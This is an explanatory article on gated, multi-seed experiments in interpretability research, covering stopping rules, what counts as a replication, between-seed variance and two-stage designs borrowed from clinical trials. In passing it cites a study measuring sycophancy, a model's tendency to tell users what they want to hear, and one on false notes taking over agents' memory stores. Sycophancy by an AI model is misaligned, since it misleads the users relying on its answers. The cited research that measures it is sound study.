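# Sequential stopping rules in interpretability experiments and their statistical costs

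## What a staged experiment is and which errors it can make

In a staged experiment, researchers collect part of the data and use it to decide whether to collect the rest. The practice is common in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks and find the circuits (small groups of connected components) behind particular behaviours. Because training a network costs money, a team will often train two or three and check whether the suspected circuit seems to be there before paying for more. Medical statisticians have studied these early looks at the data since the 1950s and know a good deal about how they affect error rates and the size of reported effects. Much of their theory carries over to neural networks, though some of it fits badly.

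### A look after three seeds

Suppose a team studies how small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, continue repeated text. If the pair "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the model should predict "B". The team suspects that two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, produce this prediction. A previous-token head in the first layer tags every word with the word before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the word tagged "A", which is "B", and copies it. To test this, the team switches both heads off and measures how much more accuracy the model loses than when two randomly chosen heads are switched off. The budget covers ten models. The team trains three, examines the results, and then decides whether to train the other seven.

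The ten models share their architecture, data and settings. They differ only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. According to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), however, parallel hardware adds some randomness that no seed removes. The team's claim about the two heads is a mechanistic finding, a claim that a model computes something in a stated way. Such claims have usually had very little replication. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that most circuit analysis looks at a single model, so nobody knows whether the circuit exists under another seed. The worry is reasonable, because a head's position can vary between seeds even when the same kind of head forms at about the same time in each, as in the small models of *Toward a Theory of Generalizability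 in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025).

The decision after the third model is a gate, a point at which the results so far determine whether the experiment continues (go) or ends (no-go). The stopping rule is the full rule for when data collection ends, including every gate. A team that would have given up after three bad seeds had a stopping rule, even if nobody wrote it down. The team makes a futility stop if it quits at the gate because a positive result now looks unlikely, and an efficacy stop if it quits because the circuit already looks established and seven more models seem unnecessary.

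The example is close to real work. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed on a synthetic language, and tracked these same two kinds of head. In all 30, the previous-token head formed first and the ability to copy followed, after 5,650 training steps in the fastest model and 7,400 in the slowest. A team that declared success after looking at any three of the models would have been right, but could not have known that from those three alone.

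### What chance can do with three numbers

Suppose removing the suspected heads lowers the three models' accuracy by 4, 6 and 11 percentage points more than removing random heads does. These figures are invented, and the results that follow are calculated from them.

The team has to rule out the null hypothesis, which is that the extra loss averages zero over all the seeds it could have drawn. The three results average 7 points. Other seeds would have given a different average, and the standard error measures how far such averages typically fall from the true one. The team calculates it by dividing the standard deviation of the individual results (3.6 points) by the square root of the number of seeds, which gives 2.1 points. The average is more than three standard errors above zero, but three results also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The usual correction is to use a t-distribution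 with two degrees of freedom, which widens the 95 per cent confidence interval to 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average. The interval then runs from −2 to 16 points and includes zero, so the team can't rule out the null hypothesis at that level.

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis were true. For these three models it is about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The sign test is cruder and uses only the direction of each result. If there is no effect, each model is equally likely to come out positive or negative, so there are eight equally likely patterns, and in two of them all three models agree. The p-value is therefore 2/8, or 0.25, which is the lowest this test can give with three models, however large the effect. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026), a paper on more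 efficient training that mostly compares methods over three seeds, reports this minimum.

The false positive rate is the chance of declaring an effect that is absent. A team that declares a circuit whenever p falls below 0.05 has set this rate at 5 per cent. Power is the chance of declaring an effect that is present. For example, the true average loss might be 7 points, with a true standard deviation of 3.6 and bell-shaped variation between seeds. A t-test on three seeds would then detect this rather large effect about 45 per cent of the time, while a t-test on ten seeds would detect it more than 99 per cent of the time.

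These calculations don't correct for measuring the wrong thing. Howe built a second synthetic language in which a previous-token head is useful on its own, and trained ten models that could not acquire induction. All ten developed the head. A gate that checked only for that head would have passed every model, though none had the full circuit, and running more seeds would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion.

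### Why teams gate anyway

The most obvious reason to run an experiment in stages is money. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of a published model, had the budget to rent hardware for only four training runs. A badly prepared run would have wasted a quarter of them, so the experimenters made four checks before each launch. In the last check, they wrote down what each possible outcome would and would not let them conclude.

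The other reason to stage experiments is that most ideas fail, and a small pilot can spare a failing idea a full-scale test. Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, describes a programme that borrowed ideas from physics to shrink language models. Of the five ideas that the paper covers in full, four went through a small pilot; Lu dropped the fifth beforehand because other researchers had already published an equivalent method. An idea went on to full-scale experiments only if its main effect exceeded the baseline noise by three standard deviations across at least three seeds. These seeds repeated the analysis of finished models and did not produce new ones. The four pilots took between about eight minutes and 3.4 hours each, and none of the ideas reached the full-scale stage. Of the eighteen concluded studies in Lu's whole catalogue, seventeen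 were negative.

A count of failures at a gate needs careful reading, though, because it includes both bad ideas and good ones that the gate wrongly rejected. In Lu's case, most of the failures reported in detail missed the threshold by a wide margin. One idea required a correlation of at least 0.65, but the pilot measured 0.016. For another, the predicted sparsity was between 0.55 and 0.75, but the result was 0.054. Low power is a poor explanation for misses that large, though it would be a much better one for an idea that fell just short.

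### From fuses to clinical trials

The theory of stopping early comes from the arms industry of the Second World War. Armitage (2013), in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, recalls work at the British Ministry of Supply, where inspectors judged large batches of fuses by testing a sample. It was more efficient to test a few fuses first, pass or fail the batch if the result was clear, and test more only if it was not.

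American statisticians had reached the same problem through weapons testing. According to Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), trials of new ordnance used up thousands of rounds, and an officer remarked to W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, that an experienced observer could often tell the result much sooner. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman suspected that a test with a flexible sample size could outperform one with a fixed size. They doubted that they could work it out quickly themselves, so they took it to the mathematician Abraham Wald. Wald's first hunch was that such tests would be weaker than the existing ones, but within two days he telephoned to say that they were stronger and that he knew how to construct them.

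In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the experimenter divides the probability of the data so far under the hypothesis of an effect by their probability under the null hypothesis after every observation. The experimenter stops and declares the effect if the ratio rises above an upper limit, stops and drops it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. For a false positive rate α and a chance β of missing a real effect, the limits are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), or 16 and 0.21 when α is 5 per cent and β is 20 per cent. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, for a choice between two fully specified hypotheses, no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

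Armitage brought the approach into medicine in the 1950s. The danger was that doctors would keep applying an ordinary significance test to accumulating data until it happened to come out positive. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 how such repeated tests inflate the false positive rate and, according to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, gave clinicians a simple table of stricter thresholds. By then trials were spreading over many hospitals, and analyzing the data after every patient had become impractical. Stuart Pocock worked out the theory of group-sequential designs, in which analysts look at the data a few times, at planned points. A ten-seed study with a gate after three is a small group-sequential design, with one look at three seeds and another at ten.

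### Three costs

A gate can make a team drop a real mechanism, because some true effects start badly. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) explains that a futility look on its own lowers power but does not raise the false positive rate. In the running example, if the team can only use the gate to quit, every mechanism it declares must still pass the unchanged final test at ten seeds, so the gate can prevent some declarations but cannot add any.

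A team is more likely to declare a mechanism that is absent if it may also claim success at the gate, or change the plan because of what it saw there. Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial of two identical treatments, each with a 30 per cent success rate. About 41 per cent of the way through, one group had 45 successes and the other 29, and the p-value was 0.042. At the end the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were much larger and the p-value was 0.212. Anyone who had stopped at the earlier point would have reported a difference that did not exist. Changing the sample size midway can be just as bad. The FDA's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) says the false positive rate is more than double its nominal value in some designs where investigators resize a trial according to the interim effect and then analyse it as if the size had been fixed in advance.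 A team that runs a few more seeds because the first three look promising is using an informal version of that design.

A staged experiment can also overstate an effect, even when the mechanism is real. An efficacy stop happens when the data look extreme, which is partly due to luck. Pocock, in *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit*, observes that striking early results, especially from trials of modest size, often shrink in later reports. A go decision creates a milder form of the same problem, because every study that reaches ten seeds includes three that had to look good before the other seven were run.

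### Seeds are not patients

The most obvious difference from medicine is sample size. One stroke trial that Ciolino and colleagues describe stopped for efficacy at its first planned look, after 174 of 690 patients. Another stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400. The standard stopping boundaries assume that averages follow a bell curve, which is true for large groups but doubtful for three seeds. Ciolino and colleagues would also reserve efficacy looks for large, late-stage trials, and machine learning experiments are usually far smaller. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison of two training methods with two runs each, which had failed to show that the methods performed equally well within a narrow margin. They calculated that the original design had about a 3 per cent chance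 of showing it, and that an 80 per cent chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests ten seeds for a small pilot, which is as many as the running example uses in its entire study.

Interpretability experiments also put no patients at risk. Armitage points out that a clear early difference ends a clinical trial for ethical reasons, whereas in the fuse factory the reasons were economic. Nobody receives an inferior treatment because a team trains seven more models after the first three looked convincing. The best argument for efficacy stops in medicine therefore doesn't apply, and the remaining reason to stop early is economic, to save compute. Stopping early may not save any time. Patients arrive over months or years, but a team with enough hardware can train ten models in parallel in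 the time it takes to train three, and then a gate only adds a delay.

Large trials also have an independent monitoring committee, whose members see the interim results and pass on little more than a recommendation to continue or stop. In an interpretability project, the person who looks at the three seeds is usually the person who proposed the circuit and wrote the code that measures it. After seeing the data, that person can decide to continue, and can also decide that the circuit should have included a third head. A rule written in advance can partly substitute for the committee. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, the experimenters recorded a prediction for one run that turned out to be wrong, and they say that having written it down prevented at least one reinterpretation after the fact.

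Model experiments are easier to rerun than clinical trials, since a team can train two more models over a weekend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how many training examples it took to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to a target rate. The number seemed to rise in the largest model, but that result rested on a single seed. After seeing all the results, the experimenters raised their spending cap to $400 and added two seeds. The new runs reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, whereas the first had needed 2,048 to 4,096. The experimenters recorded the extra runs as a deviation, kept the registered one-seed analysis as the confirmatory result, and printed the three-seed analysis next to it. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) forbids adding any seed after seeing data. That policy would have left the apparent rise unchallenged,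 but it would also have removed the temptation to add seeds more readily for an unwelcome result than for a hoped-for one.

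## Choosing what counts as one replication

Extra seeds only help if they repeat the part of the experiment that could have come out differently. In the running example, training is random, so a new training seed produces a new model. A new analysis seed changes the random choice of control heads but only repeats the measurement on the same model. The test prompts are a sample of all the repeated text the team could have used. The team also chose method settings, such as whether to switch off a head by replacing its output with zero or with its average output. These settings aren't random in the strict sense, but another competent team might have chosen differently and got a different answer.

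What the team should repeat depends on its claim. New prompts and new control heads can test the claim that two particular heads copy repeated text in one particular model, but only new training seeds can test the claim that small transformers learn to copy in this way. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, describe this as the difference between an artifact (one finished model) and the procedure that produced it. To let others study the procedure, they released 25 copies of the language model BERT that differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Each copy took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips, whereas an analysis seed often takes minutes. Teams therefore have a strong incentive to repeat only the analysis, as happened in Lu's compression pilots.

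### A thousand prompts on one model

Suppose a team trains S models and tests each on n prompts of its own. Call the variance of the true effect between models B, and the variance of single-prompt results within a model W. The average over everything then has the variance

B/S + W/(S × n).

Running more prompts shrinks only the second term. With one model, the first term stays at B regardless of the number of prompts, so a thousand prompts on one model count as a single observation for a claim about how such models learn.

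Suppose the true effect varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and single-prompt results vary with a standard deviation of 50 points. Testing one model on a thousand prompts gives a standard error of 3.9 points, and increasing the number of prompts to a hundred thousand reduces it only to 3.6. Testing ten models on a hundred prompts each, still a thousand in total, gives a standard error of 1.9. A team with one model also cannot estimate B. If it calculates a standard error from its thousand prompts alone, it gets 1.6 points, less than half the correct figure, and the team cannot detect the mistake from its data.

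The formula assumes fresh prompts for every model. If all the models see the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises all their scores together, and more seeds do not remove that error. Sellam and colleagues account for this by resampling both the models and the test examples. In each round, they independently draw a random set of each, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average. The spread of the averages over many rounds reflects both sources of chance. Sellam and colleagues also recommend pairing the conditions where possible by starting both from the same seed, so that whatever they have in common cancels. The running example is paired, since the team removes the suspected heads and the random heads from the same model.

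Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured how much such pairing can save. They tracked whether false notes took over in a memory store that AI agents write to and later read from. The study involved no training, but the same arithmetic applies. They ran five language models on each seed, and with nine seeds, differences between seeds accounted for 68.8 per cent of the variance. By the standard formula for correlated observations, the variance was larger than that of independent runs by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.688 = 3.75, so five runs on one seed were worth about 1.33 independent ones. For comparisons within a seed, this factor was only 1.14 to 1.47. With three seeds, the same calculation had put the seeds' share of the variance at 2.0 per cent, so three were too few to show that seeds mattered.

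Some teams can train several seeds for only a few of their conditions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) pools the between-seed variance from the conditions with several training runs and adds it to the error bars of those with one. This is better than leaving the variance out, but it assumes that the single-run conditions vary as much between seeds as the others, and one run per condition is not enough to check this.

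### When new training runs disagree

*Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, 2026) gives an extreme example of between-seed variance. Liao and Liang trained small transformers on artificial documents that state a fact's value several times, replace it once, and then ask for the current value. The newest value is always the rarest, so a model can answer correctly by choosing either the newest value or the rarest. To separate these rules, they edited test documents so that the old value appeared once and the new one many times, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. They then counted how often the edit pushed the model towards the old value, which was now the rarer one.

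Liao and Liang trained three models, each with a different seed, on each of 25 combinations of data settings. All 75 models were at least 99.9 per cent accurate, yet in 13 of the 25 combinations the measured share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the worst case the three shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. Each was measured on several hundred documents, with a standard error of about 0.025, so the lowest and highest were both highly significant, in opposite directions. The standard deviation between the three models works out to 0.44, nearly 18 times the standard error calculated from the documents. Liao and Liang conclude that the training run is the unit of replication.

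Their explanation is that training never rewards one rule over the other, so it leaves the choice to chance. That should make a team suspicious of any mechanism that has an equally good alternative. They also found that doubling the length of the training schedule, with the same seed and data, moved the result by up to 0.55, and that the result could drift considerably between late checkpoints of a single run. A team that compares seeds should therefore fix the schedule and the checkpoint beforehand.

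In other cases the models fall into two groups with little in between. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to count, with 250 seeds at each model size, and to add, with 200. They then tested the models on longer sequences than those in training. At many sizes, one cluster of addition models handled the longer sums and another did poorly. Hundreds of full training runs of a language model would have taken too much compute, so for Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training. They did this 80 times for each of several mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

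With 5 per cent exam questions in the mixture, most of the 80 models scored near zero because they did not give answers in the required format. At 10 per cent, they split into two clusters, one still near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20 per cent exam questions, all 80 scored around 25 per cent or higher. The clusters also appeared in a continuous measure of error, where a test for more than one peak gave p < 0.001, so they were not an artefact of marking answers right or wrong. However, the ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak, so training curves would not have warned a team of the split. The 80 models also share nearly all their original weights. They differ more than they would if only the analysis seed varied, but probably less than 80 models trained from scratch would.

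Models trained from different seeds can all learn a task yet use different parts to perform it. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a model with 51 million parameters from six seeds to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. All six learned it, and Xu's method picked out a different set of heads in each. In one model these were four heads in the first layer, and removing them cut accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent. In another they were four heads in the last two layers. Removing those late heads from the first model had almost no effect, but removing the first model's early heads from the second cut its accuracy from 53 to 25 per cent. The early heads therefore mattered in both models, and the second also used the late ones.

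Whether that counts as a successful replication depends on how the team worded its claim. The same difficulty arose in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a study of models that match opening and closing brackets. One additional seed was about as accurate as the others over long distances but relied on attention in a different layer. The paper treats this as an open question about whether the solution is unique, rather than a failure of the mechanism. That is defensible, but a team that decides such cases after seeing them can nearly always decide in its own favour. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* offers a useful checklist for deciding earlier, based on whether two mechanisms match in their function, when they develop during training, their position, their relations to other components, or the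 region of weight space they occupy. In the running example, a new seed could replicate the claim "a head in the second layer copies the word" but not "head 5 in the second layer copies the word".

### When the model stays the same

Results also vary without retraining. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) ran an automatic circuit-finding method on three trained language models and three standard tasks, using 100 resampled versions of each set of prompts. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72 per cent of their connections. Circuits were more stable with new prompts from the same generator (0.790) and with paraphrased prompts (0.799). Méloux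 and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Method settings could matter far more than prompts. On a task where the model must name a year later than a given one, two versions of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of the prompts, so neither was clearly the better explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two problems that can look alike here. One is estimation error, which more data or seeds reduce. The other is that several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well, and no number of repetitions will distinguish between them.

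Different circuits don't always imply different computations, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models in the open Pythia family. The circuits copy repeated text, as in the running example. The team varied how common the words in the prompts were and ran each extraction three times. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but those connections also helped on the other kinds of prompt. In every model but the smallest, a core common to most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The tests could find a real difference, since they detected one in small transformers trained to use separate components for two rules. A low Jaccard index is therefore weak evidence against a mechanism unless researchers also check whether one circuit can do what the other does.

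A team can also use resampling to discard the unstable parts of a circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the examples. They keep the components found in nearly every run, rule out those found in hardly any, and make no decision about the rest. They prove that, with high confidence, their decisions would stay the same after a limited number of additions, deletions or replacements in the data. By their formula, a team that requires 95 per cent agreement and wants protection against any five changes has to leave about 89 per cent of the examples out of each subset. The guarantee applies only to the model under study and does not predict what another training seed would produce.

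The largest studies of analysis seeds concern sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained these networks on the same data from the same language model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. Only 30 per cent of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 appeared under different seeds.

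Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated each feature's probability of reappearing. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, took one as a reference, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature pointing in nearly the same direction. The average probability was about 0.75, which isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figure because the models and dictionary sizes differ. Few features were near this average, since most reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of each probability is at most about 0.05. A team with three autoencoders has only two comparisons, so its estimate for any feature can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

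The unstable features mattered less. They were active less often, and removing four times as many of them still did less damage than removing stable ones. Together they covered much the same region of the model's activity under every seed, which suggests that each autoencoder divided that region differently. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a result is correct either, because a method can make the same mistake every time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares its own method of splitting up a network's parameters with transcoders, which learn to imitate a layer's computation. The transcoders agreed much better across seeds, but the paper argues that faithfulness to the model's actual mechanism is probably closer to what researchers want.

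### One unlucky set of control heads

Xu's study also shows how a single analysis seed can mislead. As in the running example, Xu compares removing a circuit with removing the same number of random heads, here drawn from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, the circuit had 11 heads. The intact model scored 4.05 per cent on a copying test, but it scored 36.05 per cent with 11 random heads removed. Taken at face value, this means that removing random heads made the model about nine times as accurate.

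Xu then drew eight more sets of random heads. With each set removed in turn, the model scored 8.02 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 8.20 points and a range from 0.65 to 28.30. The original draw was misleadingly high, more than three standard deviations above this average. These scores imply a standard error of about 3 points for the eight-draw average, so 8.02 is not reliably different from the intact model's 4.05 (p > 0.2). Leaving out the draw that gave 28.30 lowers the average to 5.1, and adding the original draw to the eight raises it to 11.1.

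The 36 per cent reflected a real improvement from removing those particular heads, since the test's 2,000 sequences put the sampling error at about 1 point. But that result was a poor guide to what removing random heads usually does. Xu tried three ways of tracing the improvement to specific heads, and none explained it. In OLMo 1B, another model of similar size, the eight extra draws had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points and the original draw was typical. One draw would have been enough there, but Xu could only know that after making the others.

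Xu recommends at least five draws when the control shows a large or surprising effect, and accepts one draw when the control looks normal. A fixed number for every model would be safer, because under Xu's rule a control that looks normal by luck never gets a second check. Each extra draw requires only another pass over the test prompts. In the running example, the team could compare the suspected heads with the average of 20 random pairs in each model. This would make each model's result more trustworthy, but the team would still have only as many replications as it has models.

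### What stayed the same

Several findings have replicated well across training seeds. In Howe's experiment, all 30 models developed the two kinds of head in the same order. Biderman and colleagues count induction heads as a success because researchers have confirmed the link between these heads and copying throughout training and in different settings. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* tracked previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. A single curve based only on training time accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly the best such head attended to the previous word. Part of that fit arises because the heads were absent at first and present later, but the 36 models did acquire them at similar times.

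Timing was also stable in Liao and Liang's study, although the choice of rule was not. Their models began with a shortcut based on the answer's position and later switched to looking the answer up. Across three seeds, the switch came after 4,220 to 6,100 steps when the old value appeared three times in each document, 1,740 to 2,660 steps when it appeared five times, and 740 to 1,180 steps when it appeared eight times. These ranges do not overlap, and each seed's figure is an average over several data settings.

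Evidence, mostly from small models, suggests that a mechanism's function and when it forms are often more stable than its exact location, or than which rule the model learns when training does not distinguish between several. In the running example, a claim that a previous-token head and an induction head work together is therefore more likely to replicate than a claim about two numbered heads.

### Present or absent, or how much

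Once the team has settled on training seeds, it has to decide what to record for each one. It can record whether the mechanism is present or how large the effect is. The size is more informative if the results form a single cluster, which is why the t-test gave a lower p-value than the sign test in the running example.

With two clusters, the average can be misleading. Suppose that 70 per cent of training seeds form the circuit and lose 10 points when the team removes the heads, while the other 30 per cent do not form it and lose nothing. The true average is 7 points, the same as in the running example, but no model has an effect of 7. If variation within the clusters is negligible, the average of three seeds can only be 0, 3.3, 6.7 or 10 points, with probabilities of about 3, 19, 44 and 34 per cent. In 37 per cent of cases, all three seeds come from the same cluster, so the team gets three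 nearly identical results and a tiny standard error, with no sign that the other cluster exists. With ten seeds, the chance that all come from the same cluster falls to about 3 per cent.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem in their memory experiment, where false notes usually either took over the store or mostly disappeared. They had decided in advance how close a run must be to a summary figure to count as described by it. By that criterion, the average described 8.2 per cent of the runs and the median 68.2 per cent. Three seeds for each of the five language models were enough to show that there were two outcomes, but not how common each one was. Those runs split eight to seven, whereas with 44 seeds per model, false notes took over in 173 of 220 runs and mostly disappeared in 39.

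Zhao and colleagues report both the share of models that succeed and the average score among those that do, rather than a single average. In their experiments with English grammar, models with three layers mostly scored around 70 per cent on a test of forming questions. Among models with six layers, most scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. An average of 70 per cent could therefore mean that every model is mediocre, or that most are perfect and the rest have learned the wrong rule.

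Three seeds will rarely show a team which situation it is in, so it has to decide partly on other grounds. If training leaves room for an equally good alternative, or if earlier work found clusters, it is safer to judge the effect in each seed as present or absent. The team should still keep the measured size for every model, because it can convert sizes to a yes or no later but not the reverse. It also needs to set the threshold before it trains the first model, since results of 4, 6 and 11 points give three successes with a threshold of 3 but two with a threshold of 5.

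## Setting a gate when each seed either shows the mechanism or does not

Once the team has fixed its threshold, each new model either shows the mechanism or does not. The team must then decide how many of the first three models must show it before training the other seven, and how many of all ten must show it before declaring the mechanism. Cancer researchers face the same two decisions in early drug trials, where a patient's tumour either shrinks enough to count as a response or doesn't. They have worked out exact answers for small samples.

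### Two stages and two thresholds

Gehan published the first such design for drug trials in 1961, in *The Determination of the Number of Patients Required*. In its usual form, doctors treat 14 patients and drop the drug if none of them responds. If a drug works in at least 20 per cent of patients, the chance that none of the 14 responds is less than 5 per cent. If anyone responds, the doctors treat a second group, large enough to estimate the response rate with a chosen precision. The plan resembles the fuse inspectors' scheme, a type known in quality control as "double sampling", according to Hutson (2025) in *Optimizing One-Sample Tests for Proportions in Single- and Two-Stage Oncology Trials*.

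Gehan's gate seldom drops a good drug, but it lets through many bad ones. A drug that works in only 5 per cent of patients has a 51 per cent chance of at least one response among 14, as Simon points out in *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (1989). Simon's designs limit both kinds of error. The researchers name a response rate p₀ that is too low to be interesting and a rate p₁ that they would not want to miss, then choose four numbers, n₁, a, N and c. In terms of seeds, they train n₁ models, continue to a total of N if at least a of the first n₁ show the mechanism, and declare the mechanism if at least c of the N show it.

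If each seed independently shows the mechanism with probability p, the chance that exactly x out of n do so is

b(x; n, p) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

The fraction counts the orders in which the x successes can occur. The chance of passing the gate is the sum of b(x; n₁, p) over every x from a to n₁. The chance of a declaration is the sum, over the same values of x, of b(x; n₁, p) times the chance that the remaining N − n₁ seeds produce at least c − x more successes. The expected number of seeds is n₁ plus the product of N − n₁ and the chance of passing.

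### Three seeds, then seven

Suppose the team continues if at least two of three models show the mechanism and declares it if at least six of ten do. The team regards a mechanism as uninteresting if it appears in 30 per cent of seeds and as common if it appears in 80 per cent. All the percentages for this study are calculated rather than measured in real models.

An uninteresting mechanism appears in exactly two of the first three seeds with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and in all three with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. It therefore passes the gate 21.6 per cent of the time. After two successes it needs at least four more from seven seeds, which has a probability of 0.126. After three successes it needs only three more, with a probability of 0.353. The chance of a declaration is

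0.189 × 0.126 + 0.027 × 0.353 = 0.033, or 3.3 per cent.

A common mechanism gives two successes with probability 0.384 and three with probability 0.512, so it passes 89.6 per cent of the time. Its chance of a declaration is

0.384 × 0.967 + 0.512 × 0.995 = 0.881, or 88.1 per cent.

Without the gate, the team would train all ten models every time and declare 4.7 per cent of uninteresting mechanisms and 96.7 per cent of common ones. The gate lowers both percentages. It also reduces the average number of models trained from ten to 4.5 for an uninteresting mechanism and 9.3 for a common one.

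Most of the lost power comes from studies that start with one success in three seeds. When the mechanism is common, 9.6 per cent of studies start this way, and 85 per cent of those would have reached six successes in ten seeds if the team had carried on.

Freitag, Li and Rauch (2024), in *Optimal futility stopping boundaries for binary endpoints*, warn that rejecting the null hypothesis does not show that the true rate is as high as p₁, which is 80 per cent in this study. If the mechanism appeared in only half of all seeds, the team would still declare it 28 per cent of the time. Six successes in ten are decent evidence that the true share is above 30 per cent, but they don't show that it is 80 per cent. The observed share also tends to be too high in studies that had to pass a gate.

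Ten seeds are enough here only because 30 and 80 per cent are so far apart. Drug trials typically look for an improvement of 10 to 20 percentage points, according to Mander and Thompson in *Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis* (2010). The smallest two-stage design in Simon's tables needs up to 39 patients to tell 30 per cent from 50 per cent with a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. A team that cares about that difference would need to plan for about four times as many seeds as in the running example.

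### Studies started and studies continued

Of 10,000 studies like this one, all of uninteresting mechanisms, about 2,160 would pass the gate and about 333 would end in a declaration. Those 333 are 3.3 per cent of all the studies but 15.4 per cent of those that passed the gate.

Both figures are right. The whole procedure, from the first seed onwards, declares 3.3 per cent of uninteresting mechanisms. Among the uninteresting mechanisms that reach ten seeds, it declares 15.4 per cent, because each already had two or three successes when its study continued and needed only three or four more from seven seeds. A reader who sees only completed studies might do the ordinary calculation for ten seeds and expect 4.7 per cent of uninteresting mechanisms to reach six successes, when more than three times as many do. Neither figure is the share of declared mechanisms that are uninteresting, which also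 depends on how many of the candidates were uninteresting.

The same split appears in Fithian, Sun and Taylor's *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014). In their example, scientists measure many quantities with a standard error of 1 and test only those whose measured value is more than 1 away from zero. With the usual test, they declare an effect when the value is more than 1.96 away from zero. A quantity whose true value is zero still has only a 5 per cent chance of giving a false positive, because it usually goes untested. Among the true zeros that are tested, about 16 per cent give a false positive. The paper's guiding principle is that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." To bring the rate among tested zeros back to 5 per cent, the scientists would have to raise the cutoff to 2.41.

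The simplest way to follow this principle is to use the first three seeds only for the gate and judge the mechanism on the other seven. If the team requires five of seven, it declares 2.9 per cent of the uninteresting mechanisms that it continues with, but its power, counted from the start of the study, falls from 88.1 to 76.3 per cent. Fithian and colleagues show that discarding the first stage wastes information. It is better to keep all the data and make the final threshold strict enough to allow for the gate. In the running example, the team would require seven of ten instead of six. It would then declare 4.1 per cent of the uninteresting mechanisms that it continues with, and its power would be 82.2 per cent.

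A researcher may decide to treat a p-value as a test only after noticing that it looks promising, and may have no second batch of data to check it on. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) compares several corrections for this problem. The simplest replaces the threshold α with α², so a researcher who considers only results with p below 0.05 would need p below 0.0025 to declare an effect. Under the null hypothesis, one in twenty of the p-values below 0.05 is also below 0.0025, so the false-positive rate among the selected results returns to 5 per cent.

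*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that such corrections are not usually needed, because the relevant error rate depends on the conclusion a researcher draws. According to the paper, someone who picks the one significant correlation out of 100 must correct for all 100 if the conclusion is that at least one of them is real, but no correction is needed if the conclusion concerns only that pair of variables. By this reasoning, 3.3 per cent is the right figure for a team that makes a claim about one mechanism and counts its error rate from the first seed.

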